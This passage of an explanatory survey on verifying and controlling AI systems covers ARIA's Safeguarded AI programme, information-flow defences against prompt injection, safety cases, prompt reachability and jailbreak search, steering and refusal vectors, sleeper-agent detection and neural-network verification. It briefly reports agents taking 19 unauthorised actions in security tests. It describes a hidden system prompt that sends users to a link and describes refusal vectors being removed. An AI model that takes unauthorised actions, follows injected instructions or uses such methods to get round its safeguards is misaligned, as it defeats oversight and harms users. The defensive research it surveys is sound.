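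Both papers therefore recommend starting with narrow problems, such as building a computer that nobody can log into without valid credentials, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, or an AI chip that stops working outside a permitted area. Proving that a synthesiser checks each order against a list of dangerous sequences requires no model of the human body. But writing the list still requires knowledge of biology, and the proof doesn't cover any dangerous sequence missing from it.

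The reply is a sound plan of work, because each of these devices would be useful by itself. But it doesn't support the larger claim, because a collection of verified locks wouldn't control a general system that can also persuade a person to open the door.

Recent progress has mostly been in writing proofs. Tegmark reports that AI systems produced verified code in 82% of attempts with Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but in only 44% with Rust and 27% with Lean. These rates measure whether a program meets its given specification, but the specification itself may be wrong.

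### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has tried to put guaranteed safe AI into practice through a dedicated programme. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple launched it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a gatekeeper, and so build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

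Part of the money was for training specialised AI systems to do the modelling and proving. Dalrymple cancelled the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from the specialised systems to tools that general-purpose models could use. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

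Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, adds a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, writing that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure.

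Ammann cites HACMS as a precedent for this focus. In this programme, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attack by expert testers. The test systems included a manned helicopter, and the components included seL4, the core of an operating system. However, the components were conventional code, so their success is evidence for verified software and not for a gatekeeper around a general AI.

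ARIA also opened a rolling call for further cybersecurity projects in September 2026. According to *Safeguarded AI*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, a central partner will attack each verified system. These attacks should expose some bad specifications and some attackers left out of the threat model, which a proof checker can't find. The programme, due to finish at the end of 2027, began as a plan for controlling powerful AI but for now focuses mainly on protecting other systems from it.

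### Security from the system around the model

Unlike a conventional program, an AI agent that reads email and makes payments is vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text the agent reads, such as an email. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of text. Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, but nobody can prove that it always will. Developers can also design the surrounding system to limit the damage if an instruction does fool the model.

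*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) recommends principles that engineers have used for five decades. Under *least privilege*, each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and under *complete mediation*, the system checks every access. Neither principle requires knowledge of the neural network.

*Information-flow control* expresses such principles mathematically by attaching labels to data. *SPA* (2026) traces it to two older rules. Under the Bell–LaPadula rule, secret information may not reach anyone without permission to see it. Under the Biba rule, information from an untrustworthy source may not influence an action that requires a trustworthy one. For example, the first rule stops an email agent from sending bank details to a stranger, and the second stops a stranger's email from influencing where the agent sends money.

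Applying these rules in the obvious way keeps an agent secure but stops it from doing some of the tasks users ask for. The FIDES system, for example, keeps one combined label for everything in the planning model's context. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice. The invoice came from outside, so the label becomes untrusted if the planner reads it, and a strict rule then forbids the payment.

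CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan to find the plumber's latest invoice, read the amount, and pay it to the plumber's account in the address book. The other reads the email but can't make payments. If the email contains an order to pay somebody else, only the second model sees it. A false amount could still get through, so the system also tracks where the amount came from and checks it against a policy before paying.

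The design has trouble with requests such as "do whatever my landlord's email asks", because nobody can plan the work before reading the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that switching on the policy checks also halves CaMeL's usefulness on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack. It warns that leading systems of this type can get the tracking wrong where data enter or leave, and that the exceptions they allow are hard to audit.

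*The LLMbda Calculus* proposes a small programming language in which every value carries a label, along with a program that runs the agent and has machine-checked security theorems. On the banking tasks, an agent written in this language was about as useful as CaMeL without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The new system's designers made the comparison, which covers only banking. The two successful attacks don't refute the theorems, because the theorems concern the flow of labelled data, which is not how the benchmark defines a successful attack.

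How much usefulness an agent loses also depends on how its developers arrange it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) models multi-agent systems as graphs and calculates the loss without running a language model. Some features of the graph predicted the loss with rank correlations of up to 0.96, and more densely connected systems tended to lose less. A developer could therefore compare designs before choosing a model. Beyond a certain point, a system can become more useful only if somebody deliberately relaxes a label, and the paper's theorem doesn't establish when that is wise.

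For AI agents, this is the best evidence that security doesn't have to wait for a theory of networks. It relies on an old theory about where information may go, so its guarantee is limited. It can stop an email from determining who gets paid, but not the second model from misreading £100 as £1,000. *SPA* adds that when a system uses more elaborate rules, its guarantee depends on whether people wrote each tool's policy correctly.

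### What could go into a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings now use it too, and some researchers want to extend it to the most advanced AI. Engineers start the document when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system, which addresses the problem of updates.

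A safety case for the hospital robot would divide the claim that it is "safe enough for this ward" into smaller ones. The braking theorem would support one of them. Others, such as "the sensors detect people" and "staff maintain the brakes", would need tests and records.

Tests support weaker claims than people tend to think. If a self-driving car drives a million miles without an intervention, the $3/n$ rule for failure-free trials given earlier puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the same record shows the car probably fails less than once in a million miles.

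Engineers often strengthen such evidence by using two components. Suppose two image networks detect people, and each misses one person in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same person once in a million. But attacks on one network often work on another (see the previous section). If the second network misses half of the people the first one misses, both fail once in 2,000. A theory of why attacks transfer would help an assessor decide when it is valid to multiply the two rates.

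Few of the theoretical results about networks could enter a safety case today, because it needs statements about the actual system and its use:

| Result | Claim it could support | What the case would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Information-flow theorem | Untrusted text can't choose who receives a payment | Correct labels and policies |
| Certificate from randomised smoothing | No change below a stated size alters this answer | Evidence that attackers are limited to such changes |
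| Causal abstraction test | The network followed this algorithm on the tested inputs | Evidence about other inputs |
| Local learning coefficient | A change during training calls for new tests | The new tests |

The first two could directly support a safety claim, while the last two are more useful for deciding what to test. The universal law of robustness wouldn't help, because it rules out almost no real networks once its constants are filled in.

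Even a good argument isn't enough for trust if outsiders can't examine the evidence. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that "safety case" and similar terms have also become tools of American industrial policy, and that it is often unclear who assessed a model. Dong recommends replicable tests by third parties. Cryptography could also let a developer prove what happened without revealing a model's weights. Relatedly, Ammann says that a regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question.

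Dalrymple et al. and Dong both compare AI with nuclear arms control, where rival states relied on verification because they didn't trust each other. Dong qualifies the comparison, noting that models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently during an inspection, so verification has to be continuous.

### Unauthorised actions in 2026

Dong reports that on 4 August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cybersecurity tests. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the tests caused no known harm. Dong doesn't give the causes, and the number of actions alone isn't enough to tell whether the problem was missing theory or faulty configuration.

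Configuration errors are easy to confuse with gaps in theory, because an action can be unauthorised but still possible. Suppose an agent connects to a computer that its instructions put off limits. If the testers wrongly believed they had blocked the connection, the configuration was at fault, and least privilege and complete mediation would have prevented the connection without a better understanding of the model. But if the agent needed open access to do its job, the only barrier left was the model's tendency to follow instructions. The gap in theory would then matter, because no current theory can guarantee that tendency.

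Formal verification could help with the first kind of failure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks formal verification ninth in importance, gives the example of ensuring that an agent can operate only within approved systems. Somebody would still have to list those systems correctly, because the list is part of the specification and a mistake in it would not invalidate the proof.

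To tell the two kinds of failure apart, an investigator would have to know the agent's instructions, which connections the system allowed, and what the agent did. Dong recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used, and what actions it took. These records would give people outside the company much of this evidence.

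## Controllability and what theory says about steering a model

No current theory guarantees that a model will follow its instructions. A more basic question, which engineers who build autopilots settle first, is whether any sequence of inputs can bring the machine to the state they want. Control theory, the mathematics they use, answers this exactly for simple machines, and researchers have recently begun to ask the same question about language models.

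### A cart on a track

In control theory, a system is *controllable* if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time. Suppose the state $x$ is a list of two numbers that changes at each step according to

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the operator's input and the vector $B$ determines which parts of the state it affects. Starting from zero, two steps give $x_2 = AB\,u_0 + B\,u_1$. The operator can therefore reach every combination of the vectors $AB$ and $B$. If these two point along different lines, the combinations cover every possible state, and the matrix $[B \;\, AB]$ has rank 2. If they lie on the same line, the rank is 1 and most states are out of reach.

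Take a cart whose state is its position and its speed, with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At each step the cart moves by its speed, and the speed stays the same unless the operator changes it. For a motor that changes the speed, $B = (0, 1)$ and $AB = (1, 1)$. The matrix with columns $B$ and $AB$ has rank 2, so the cart is controllable. To move it 5 metres and stop it there, the operator raises the speed by 5 and then lowers it by 5.

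If we replace the motor with a device that shifts the cart along the track without changing its speed, then $B = (1, 0)$ and $AB = (1, 0)$, so the rank is 1. The operator can put the cart anywhere, but a cart rolling at 3 metres per step will roll at that speed forever.

The test shows what is possible when the inputs can be any size. If the motor can change the speed by at most 1 per step, the same 5-metre trip takes five steps instead of two. Controllability also doesn't mean that the system will stay where the operator puts it. The motor can bring the cart to the 5-metre mark at a speed of 3, but one step later the cart is at 8 metres.

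### Working out the state from the outputs

A system is *observable* if its inputs and outputs are enough to determine its internal state. With a position sensor, the cart is observable, because the difference between two readings gives the speed. With only a speedometer it isn't, because no number of speed readings reveals where the cart is. The test mirrors the one for controllability. The engineer checks whether $C$ and $CA$ point along different lines, where the vector $C$ describes what the sensor measures. For the position sensor they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and for the speedometer both are (0, 1).

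Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, apply this idea to language models and place their work within interpretability. A language model produces one token at a time and takes each one back as input, so its working memory is a window of the most recent tokens. Once the output is as long as the window, an outsider has seen everything in it. Liu and colleagues prove that a text-only model with nothing hidden is observable in this sense. An outsider who also has the weights can recompute every activation, but this doesn't explain what the activations mean.

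The result changes when a company puts a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, before the conversation and hides it from the user. In tests with 100 different one-token system prompts, up to about 35% of the resulting internal states led to identical text in GPT-2, and up to 20% in LLaMA-2-7B, even after 100 tokens. A user message optimised to expose the differences reduced the share to 1% in a test on GPT-2, but still didn't identify the hidden prompt uniquely.

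They also built a malicious hidden prompt for LLaMA-2-7B. When a user asked whether large language models are dangerous, the answer began exactly as it would have without the prompt, then directed the user to a link. Prompts like this took less than ten minutes to make on old graphics cards. The model's internal states differed from the start, but a user who checked only the text would have had no warning until the link appeared. The provider can thus control internal states that the user can't observe.

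Classical control theory fits some models more directly. Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, keeps a list of numbers, its state, which it updates at each token, much like the cart's state. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) uses this state to define an "influence score" for each token, which approximates how far the token can move the state, weighted by how much of that movement shows up in the output.

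### Which words a prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat the prompt as the input and the rest of the text as the state. Given a fixed piece of text $x_0$, an output $y$ is *reachable* with $k$ tokens if some prompt of at most $k$ tokens, placed before the text, makes the model continue with $y$. (The model always picks its most likely token, so chance plays no part.) Strictly, a model is controllable only if every possible output is reachable from every text. Nobody can check that, so they define a version that they can measure on a collection of texts and targets. A model is *$k$-$\epsilon$ controllable* if

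$$\Pr\big[\,y \notin \mathcal{R}^k(x_0)\,\big] \le \epsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{R}^k(x_0)$ is the set of outputs reachable with $k$ tokens.

One experiment searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a model follow a short Wikipedia passage with a chosen next token. For Falcon-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters, the search succeeded for 97% of the tokens that actually came next in the article, 89% of the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, and 46% of tokens drawn evenly from the whole ranking.

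The 46% is a lower bound, because a failed search doesn't prove that no working prompt exists. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about $10^{48}$ ten-token prompts, and the search tries only a tiny fraction of them.

A proof that an output is *un*reachable has to come from the mathematics of the model. Bhargava and colleagues have one for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. The layer's output is a sum of contributions from the prompt and from the fixed text. If the fixed text pulls the output away from the target more strongly than $k$ prompt tokens can correct, no prompt of that length will work. In their notation, the target is unreachable if

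$$\|Y_{x,\perp}\| > k\gamma,$$

where the left side is the part of the fixed text's contribution that is perpendicular to the target, and $\gamma$ limits how much one prompt token can offset. If the perpendicular part has length 3 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the theorem rules out prompts of five tokens but not of six. A real model has dozens of layers with other operations between them, so this doesn't yet show that any particular sentence is out of a chatbot's reach.

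The search results suggest that an output's low probability is not enough to keep a model from producing it. Among the tokens the search could reach, unlikely ones didn't need noticeably longer prompts than likely ones. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Attackers also run such searches. For prompts of four or more tokens, Bhargava and colleagues used a program that Zou and colleagues developed to write "jailbreaks", prompts that make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

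A model that was fully controllable in the engineering sense would be completely insecure, because anyone who could write to it could make it output anything. An operator needs a model with a wide reachable set for the operator's own instructions and a narrow one for everyone else's. Bhargava and colleagues put their prompts before the fixed text, in the position of an operator's system prompt, which comes before a user's message. But the definition of reachability doesn't distinguish people who are entitled to steer the model from people who aren't.

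### Can a model write at a requested level of formality?

Operators mostly use ordinary requests, not strings of tokens found by a search program. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) present *GenCtrl*, a toolkit for estimating what such requests can achieve. They point out that people who try to control a model usually assume, without testing, that the desired output is reachable, that it is reachable from any starting point, and that the model's output corresponds to what they asked for. They call this last property *calibration*.

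Their method needs no knowledge of the model's internals. Divide the possible results into $N$ bins, such as ten levels of formality. If a random request lands in a certain bin with probability at least $p$, then $m$ requests all miss that bin with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any such bin is at most $N(1-p)^m$, which is below $\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

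With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 5%, 104 requests are enough. The program then repeats this from many starting texts and keeps only the results reached from all of them. A result that fewer than 90% of starting texts can reach has less than a 0.25% chance of being kept after 57 rounds. Each round needs a stricter test because any of them could go wrong. About 180 requests per round, or some 10,000 in total, give an overall confidence of about 90%.

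In the main experiment, the researchers asked three small models for a story with a specified formality score between 0 and 1. A separate program scored each story, and an automatic reply gave the model the requested and actual scores and indicated whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the request, none of the models could cover the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The two successful models often overshot despite this feedback.

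Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models could reach a wider range of formality, but calibration mostly stopped improving at around 4 billion parameters. Without examples, even the largest model missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking a formality at random. A model can thus be capable of every level of formality and still rarely produce the one a user asks for. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated on simpler requests for an even or odd number, or for a string of a certain length. Image generators had more trouble, and even the best of them typically missed by 3.5 when asked for between 0 and 20 objects.

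Cheng and colleagues stress that each guarantee covers only the chosen requests, starting texts and scoring program. The choice of requests matters most for security. The test labels an output "unreachable" if random requests almost never produce it, which is useful for predicting what ordinary customers will see. But a ten-token jailbreak would hardly ever turn up in a random sample, so a dangerous output could be labeled unreachable even though an attacker can easily produce it. The toolkit also treats the model as a black box and can't show why SmolLM3-3B failed.

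### Adding a vector to the activations

Prompts aren't the only way to steer a model. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, a survey of the links between the two fields, also cover edits to a model's parameters and interventions on its activations. The most common activation method uses a *steering vector*. To make a model write more formally, a researcher runs it on formal and informal texts, averages the activations $h$ of one layer over each group, and subtracts:

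$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{formal}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{informal}].$$

Whenever the model runs, a program replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The weights don't change, so this needs no retraining, and the operator can switch it off at any time.

Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who compared a model's activations on requests it refused with its activations on similar requests it answered. Moving the activations along the vector between the two strongly changed how often the model refused. A developer can use this to make a model more cautious, but anyone with the weights can also use it to make the model less cautious.

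The same kind of vector can also be used to monitor a model. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024. They built a vector from the answers "yes" and "no" to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" and measured how far each new input's activations pointed along it. This measure correctly ranked a triggered input against an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, and using it didn't require knowing how the trigger worked. They think the triggered activations were so different that many other directions would also have separated them from ordinary ones. A flaw that arose by accident might not stand out so clearly.

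Prompting is a simpler alternative to steering for controlling a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, for the finding that prompting often outperforms methods that intervene on a model's internals. However, models follow their instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer, and prompting leaves the underlying model unchanged for an attacker who gets around the prompt.

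Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, changes the weights themselves. But Barez and colleagues report that it often suppresses a dangerous ability without removing it, and later training on an unrelated task can bring the ability back. Keeping dangerous material out of the original training data seems to last longer. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material about biological threats, then tried to teach it to the finished 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens. Filtering is also the most expensive option because it requires training the model from scratch.

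### Why a steering vector can fail

Barez and colleagues call steering brittle, because a vector that works for one model, task or type of text may not work for another. Some of the reasons follow from the formula. Let $s(h)$ be a score for the behaviour that the operator wants. For a small $\alpha$,

$$s(h + \alpha v) \approx s(h) + \alpha\, v \cdot \nabla s(h).$$

The gradient $\nabla s(h)$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and it differs from input to input. The researcher computes $v$ only once, from averages, so steering can raise the average score while lowering the score on many inputs. For example, if $v$ raises the score by 2 on 70 inputs out of 100 and lowers it by 1 on the other 30, the average gain is 1.1.

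Superposition can also cause side effects. Suppose feature 3 is active with a strength of 1 in the pentagon network described earlier, which filters out interference by subtracting 0.31 from each reading. If an operator adds one unit of feature 1, the unfiltered reading of feature 3 falls from 1 to 0.19, and the filter removes it completely. Real networks have far more dimensions, so a single deletion this drastic is less likely, but a strong steering vector could slightly disturb many features.

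Not every concept lies along a straight line. If a model stored the hours of the day as points on a circle, the straight path from three o'clock to nine would pass through the centre, which represents no hour. Barez and colleagues describe newer methods that follow such curves. Other methods search for the vector that best produces the desired behaviour, which is more flexible than subtracting averages but takes much more computing power.

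Successful steering is evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but Barez and colleagues warn against treating it as an explanation of how the model normally produces that behaviour. Adding the steering vector may change several features at once or work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Establishing what the model normally computes requires a stricter test, such as the interchange interventions of causal abstraction. An operator who only wants formal letters may not need that test, but one who relies on a refusal vector to block dangerous requests should care about it, because the vector may not work on an unfamiliar type of request.

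### What no program can decide

An operator might want to check beforehand that a system will never do a certain thing, instead of steering it as it runs. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits such checks. For any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks, no general method can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property, unless all programs have it or none do.

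The proof shows that any such method would also solve a problem known to be unsolvable. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "launch". For any program $P$, we could write a new program that runs $P$ with its output switched off and then prints "launch". The new program prints the word if and only if $P$ finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program eventually finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this is impossible, because we could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the prediction.

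Rice's theorem rules out a verification method that works for *all* programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular one. A language model with a fixed context window and a limit on the length of its replies has a finite number of possible inputs and always stops. A computer could in principle try them all, though this would take an astronomical amount of computation. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that can write programs of any kind and run them for any length of time.

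The best reply is that engineers can design a system so that the property they need is easy to prove, instead of accepting arbitrary programs. For example, a short program could run $P$, hold back each message until it is complete, and delete every message that contains "launch". Anyone can verify that the combined system never prints the word, even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary $P$ would print it. The gatekeepers in guaranteed safe AI rely on the same idea. Rice's theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A cautious company would then deploy only the systems that receive a "yes", and would reject some harmless systems because their safety is too hard to prove.

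The filter for "launch" would still let through "l-a-u-n-c-h", or the same order in French, because its specification covers only one string of letters.

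## Scalability and the cost of proof

Rice's theorem does not apply to image classifiers or to language models with a fixed context window, so a program with enough time can always determine whether any permitted change to a picture alters a classifier's answer. Whether this is practical depends on how much time the program needs and how fast that time grows with the size of the network.

### Two cases for every undecided unit

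Many networks consist mainly of *ReLU* units. Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs to a total $z$ and outputs

$$\max(0, z),$$

so it is either on, when it passes the total along unchanged, or off, when it outputs zero. Once a program knows which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and finding the worst input in a permitted range is a routine calculation.

A unit is undecided if some permitted inputs turn it on and others turn it off. Each undecided unit doubles the number of cases to check. Thirty of them give $2^{30}$ cases, about a billion, which a program could check in 18 minutes at a million per second. With 60 undecided units, it would need more than 36,000 years.

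In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, since anyone can run the network on it. But settling whether one exists is hard for much the same reason as finding circuits, because a program can quickly turn any logical formula into a network. For example, take the condition "A or B or not C", and let the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

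$$\max(0,\; c - a - b)$$

outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 otherwise. A network with one such unit per condition can count the false ones, so asking whether its total can be zero is the same as asking whether all the conditions can hold together. (A few more units rule out inputs such as 0.5.)

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs. The contest includes 100 networks built in this way from formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 programs solved all 100, even though 100 variables have about $10^{30}$ combinations of values. Random formulas of this size are often much easier than the worst case.

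### Bounds instead of cases

Verifiers avoid checking most of the cases by computing bounds on the units' values. Suppose a network takes an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and adds up two units, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$. The goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The crudest method tracks each unit's lowest and highest value. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so it concludes that their sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose because the two units never reach their maxima together.

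A better one encloses each undecided unit between straight lines. When $z$ is between −1 and 1, $\max(0, z)$ never rises above $(z+1)/2$. The output is therefore at most

$$\frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1.$$

The $x$ cancels because the lines preserve the relation between the two units. This proves the claim without considering any cases, and 1 happens to be the true maximum.

In a larger network, the lines leave some slack, which builds up from layer to layer. If the final bound is too loose, the verifier picks an undecided unit and calculates separate bounds for "on" and "off". These are tighter and often decide other units as well. The verifier stops splitting a branch once its bound is good enough and keeps splitting the rest. α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, runs this method, called *branch and bound*, on graphics processors and adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the bounds as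 tight as possible.

Verification has become much faster. One set of questions concerns networks of 300 units that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When Katz's group first tried to answer them, the runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three programs answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them. Newer hardware explains part of the speedup, but no hardware could check $2^{300}$ cases one by one.

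### What the competition verified

These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 networks:

| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
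| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network was VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and contains the unit that responds to birds' heads. The proofs cover only 18 small regions of input. Each region consists of small changes to one picture, and some allow only a single pixel to change. The result is therefore further from practical use than the network's size suggests.

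The number of undecided units and the type of unit both matter more than the number of parameters. Transformers multiply activations together and apply exponentials to them. These operations are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU unit, and the winner left 77 questions unanswered on networks with at most 76,000 parameters. GPT-2 is more than a thousand times larger than those networks. Ladner and Althoff verified sparse autoencoders one layer at a time because the tools don't yet scale to a whole language model.

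Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. These results may be right, but this test can't confirm them, because the people who set the questions had removed those for which they could find a counterexample. A program that always answered "proved" would probably have scored just as well.

Developers can train networks to be easier to certify, but certifying them can still take a lot of computing time. One of the organisers, Konstantin Kaulen, gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six such networks, and it ran out of time on 2,994. For one CIFAR-10 network, widening the layers raised the share of questions that timed out from 6.58% to 14.33%. The 1,433 timeouts on the wider network would have taken more than 16 days on a single machine.

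A verifier is also a large program that may have bugs, so a result it reports as proved may be wrong. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, including the winner, which gave one. Most of these answers came from a last-minute error in one tool's counterexample files. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques therefore cannot rule out faults in the software that actually runs. Its test collection includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

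### Shorter proofs from understanding

The competition's tools use a network's layout and weights, but no knowledge of what the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether that knowledge makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

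The researchers first worked out how the models do the task. A model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. Given 10, 20, 40 and 37, it puts about 98% of its attention on the 40. If the last number is 39 instead, that share drops to 77%, which is still usually enough for a correct answer.

They then wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a guaranteed minimum for a model's accuracy. The simplest runs the model on all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million, and requires no understanding of how the model works. A second uses the fact that attention averages what it copies. If the model is right on every simpler sequence with the same largest number, the same last number and only one of the others, it must also be right when the others are mixed. To cover 10, 20, 40, 37, for example, the proof checks sequences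 such as 10, 10, 40, 37 and 20, 20, 40, 37. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of possible values, however long the sequence is. The other 100 strategies are "sub-cubic". They reduce the computation further by replacing parts of the model with simplified descriptions and assuming the worst about whatever the descriptions leave out.

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
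|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder approximation of one part | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The exhaustive proof takes about four million times as much computation as the cubic one, but its guarantee is less than five points higher. The guarantee gets worse quickly in the rows below the cubic proof. The one in the last row is worthless, since a model guessing at random would be right about 1.6% of the time.

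The refinement in the fourth row shows how understanding a model can improve a proof. Suppose one part of a model adds 5 or −5 to a score, depending on the largest number, and another part adds the opposite, give or take 1. The total never falls below −1. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gives a lower bound of −5 − 6 = −11. If we know that the second part depends mostly on the largest number, we can move its average for each largest number into the first part before taking the worst cases, which gives a bound of −1. This takes little extra computation, and in the experiment it doubled the guarantee.

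Testing such a model on ten thousand random sequences would normally give its average accuracy to within 0.1 points, so nobody needs a proof for that. The experiment matters more as a test of explanations. Among proofs of the same type that required the same amount of computation, Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees for models that fitted the simplified description more closely, so the tightness of the guarantee can measure the quality of the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. It gives interpretability researchers one of the objective measures that Moshkovitz and colleagues say the field lacks.

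It also suggests that proofs at scale would have to avoid checking every sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 20 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ sequences, but only about $10^{14}$ combinations of three tokens and 2.5 billion pairs. A proof whose computation grows with the cube or square of the vocabulary size might therefore be feasible, although exhaustive checking never will be. But these models had a single attention layer and none of the other processing blocks in a real language model, and the proof that averaging is harmless relies on that simplicity.

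### Small errors that nobody can explain

Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the part of the model they couldn't describe. The model computes its attention by multiplying several matrices, and the product is very nearly a simple pattern, with a strength of about 7,800 on their scale, compared with 13 for the next strongest component. Simplifying the product itself caused little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the parts left out combine, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the guarantee useless.

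A small calculation shows how this happens. Let $x$ and $y$ lie between −1 and 1, and let a layer replace them with

$$\frac{x+y}{\sqrt 2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{x-y}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each result lies between −1.41 and 1.41. A program that tracks only these ranges will calculate a range of ±2 after a second identical layer, and ±1,024 after 20. But the second layer exactly undoes the first, so after 20 layers the two numbers are $x$ and $y$ again. Multiplying the layers together would reveal this, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that multiplication. A person can notice the cancellation in this example, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many real networks there is no short explanation for why small errors don't add up, so a proof would have to check this in full.

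### Estimates that presume independence

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proof in such cases with reasoning about typical behavior. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, has made this its main line of research and described it as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. The approach uses *heuristic arguments*, which treat the parts of a system as independent until someone finds a reason to think they aren't.

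Suppose a network does something catastrophic only when six particular units are all on, and each is on for 10% of inputs. From these figures alone, a proof can say only that the catastrophe happens on at most 10% of inputs, because the six units might always come on together. A heuristic argument multiplies the probabilities:

$$0.1^6 = 0.000001.$$

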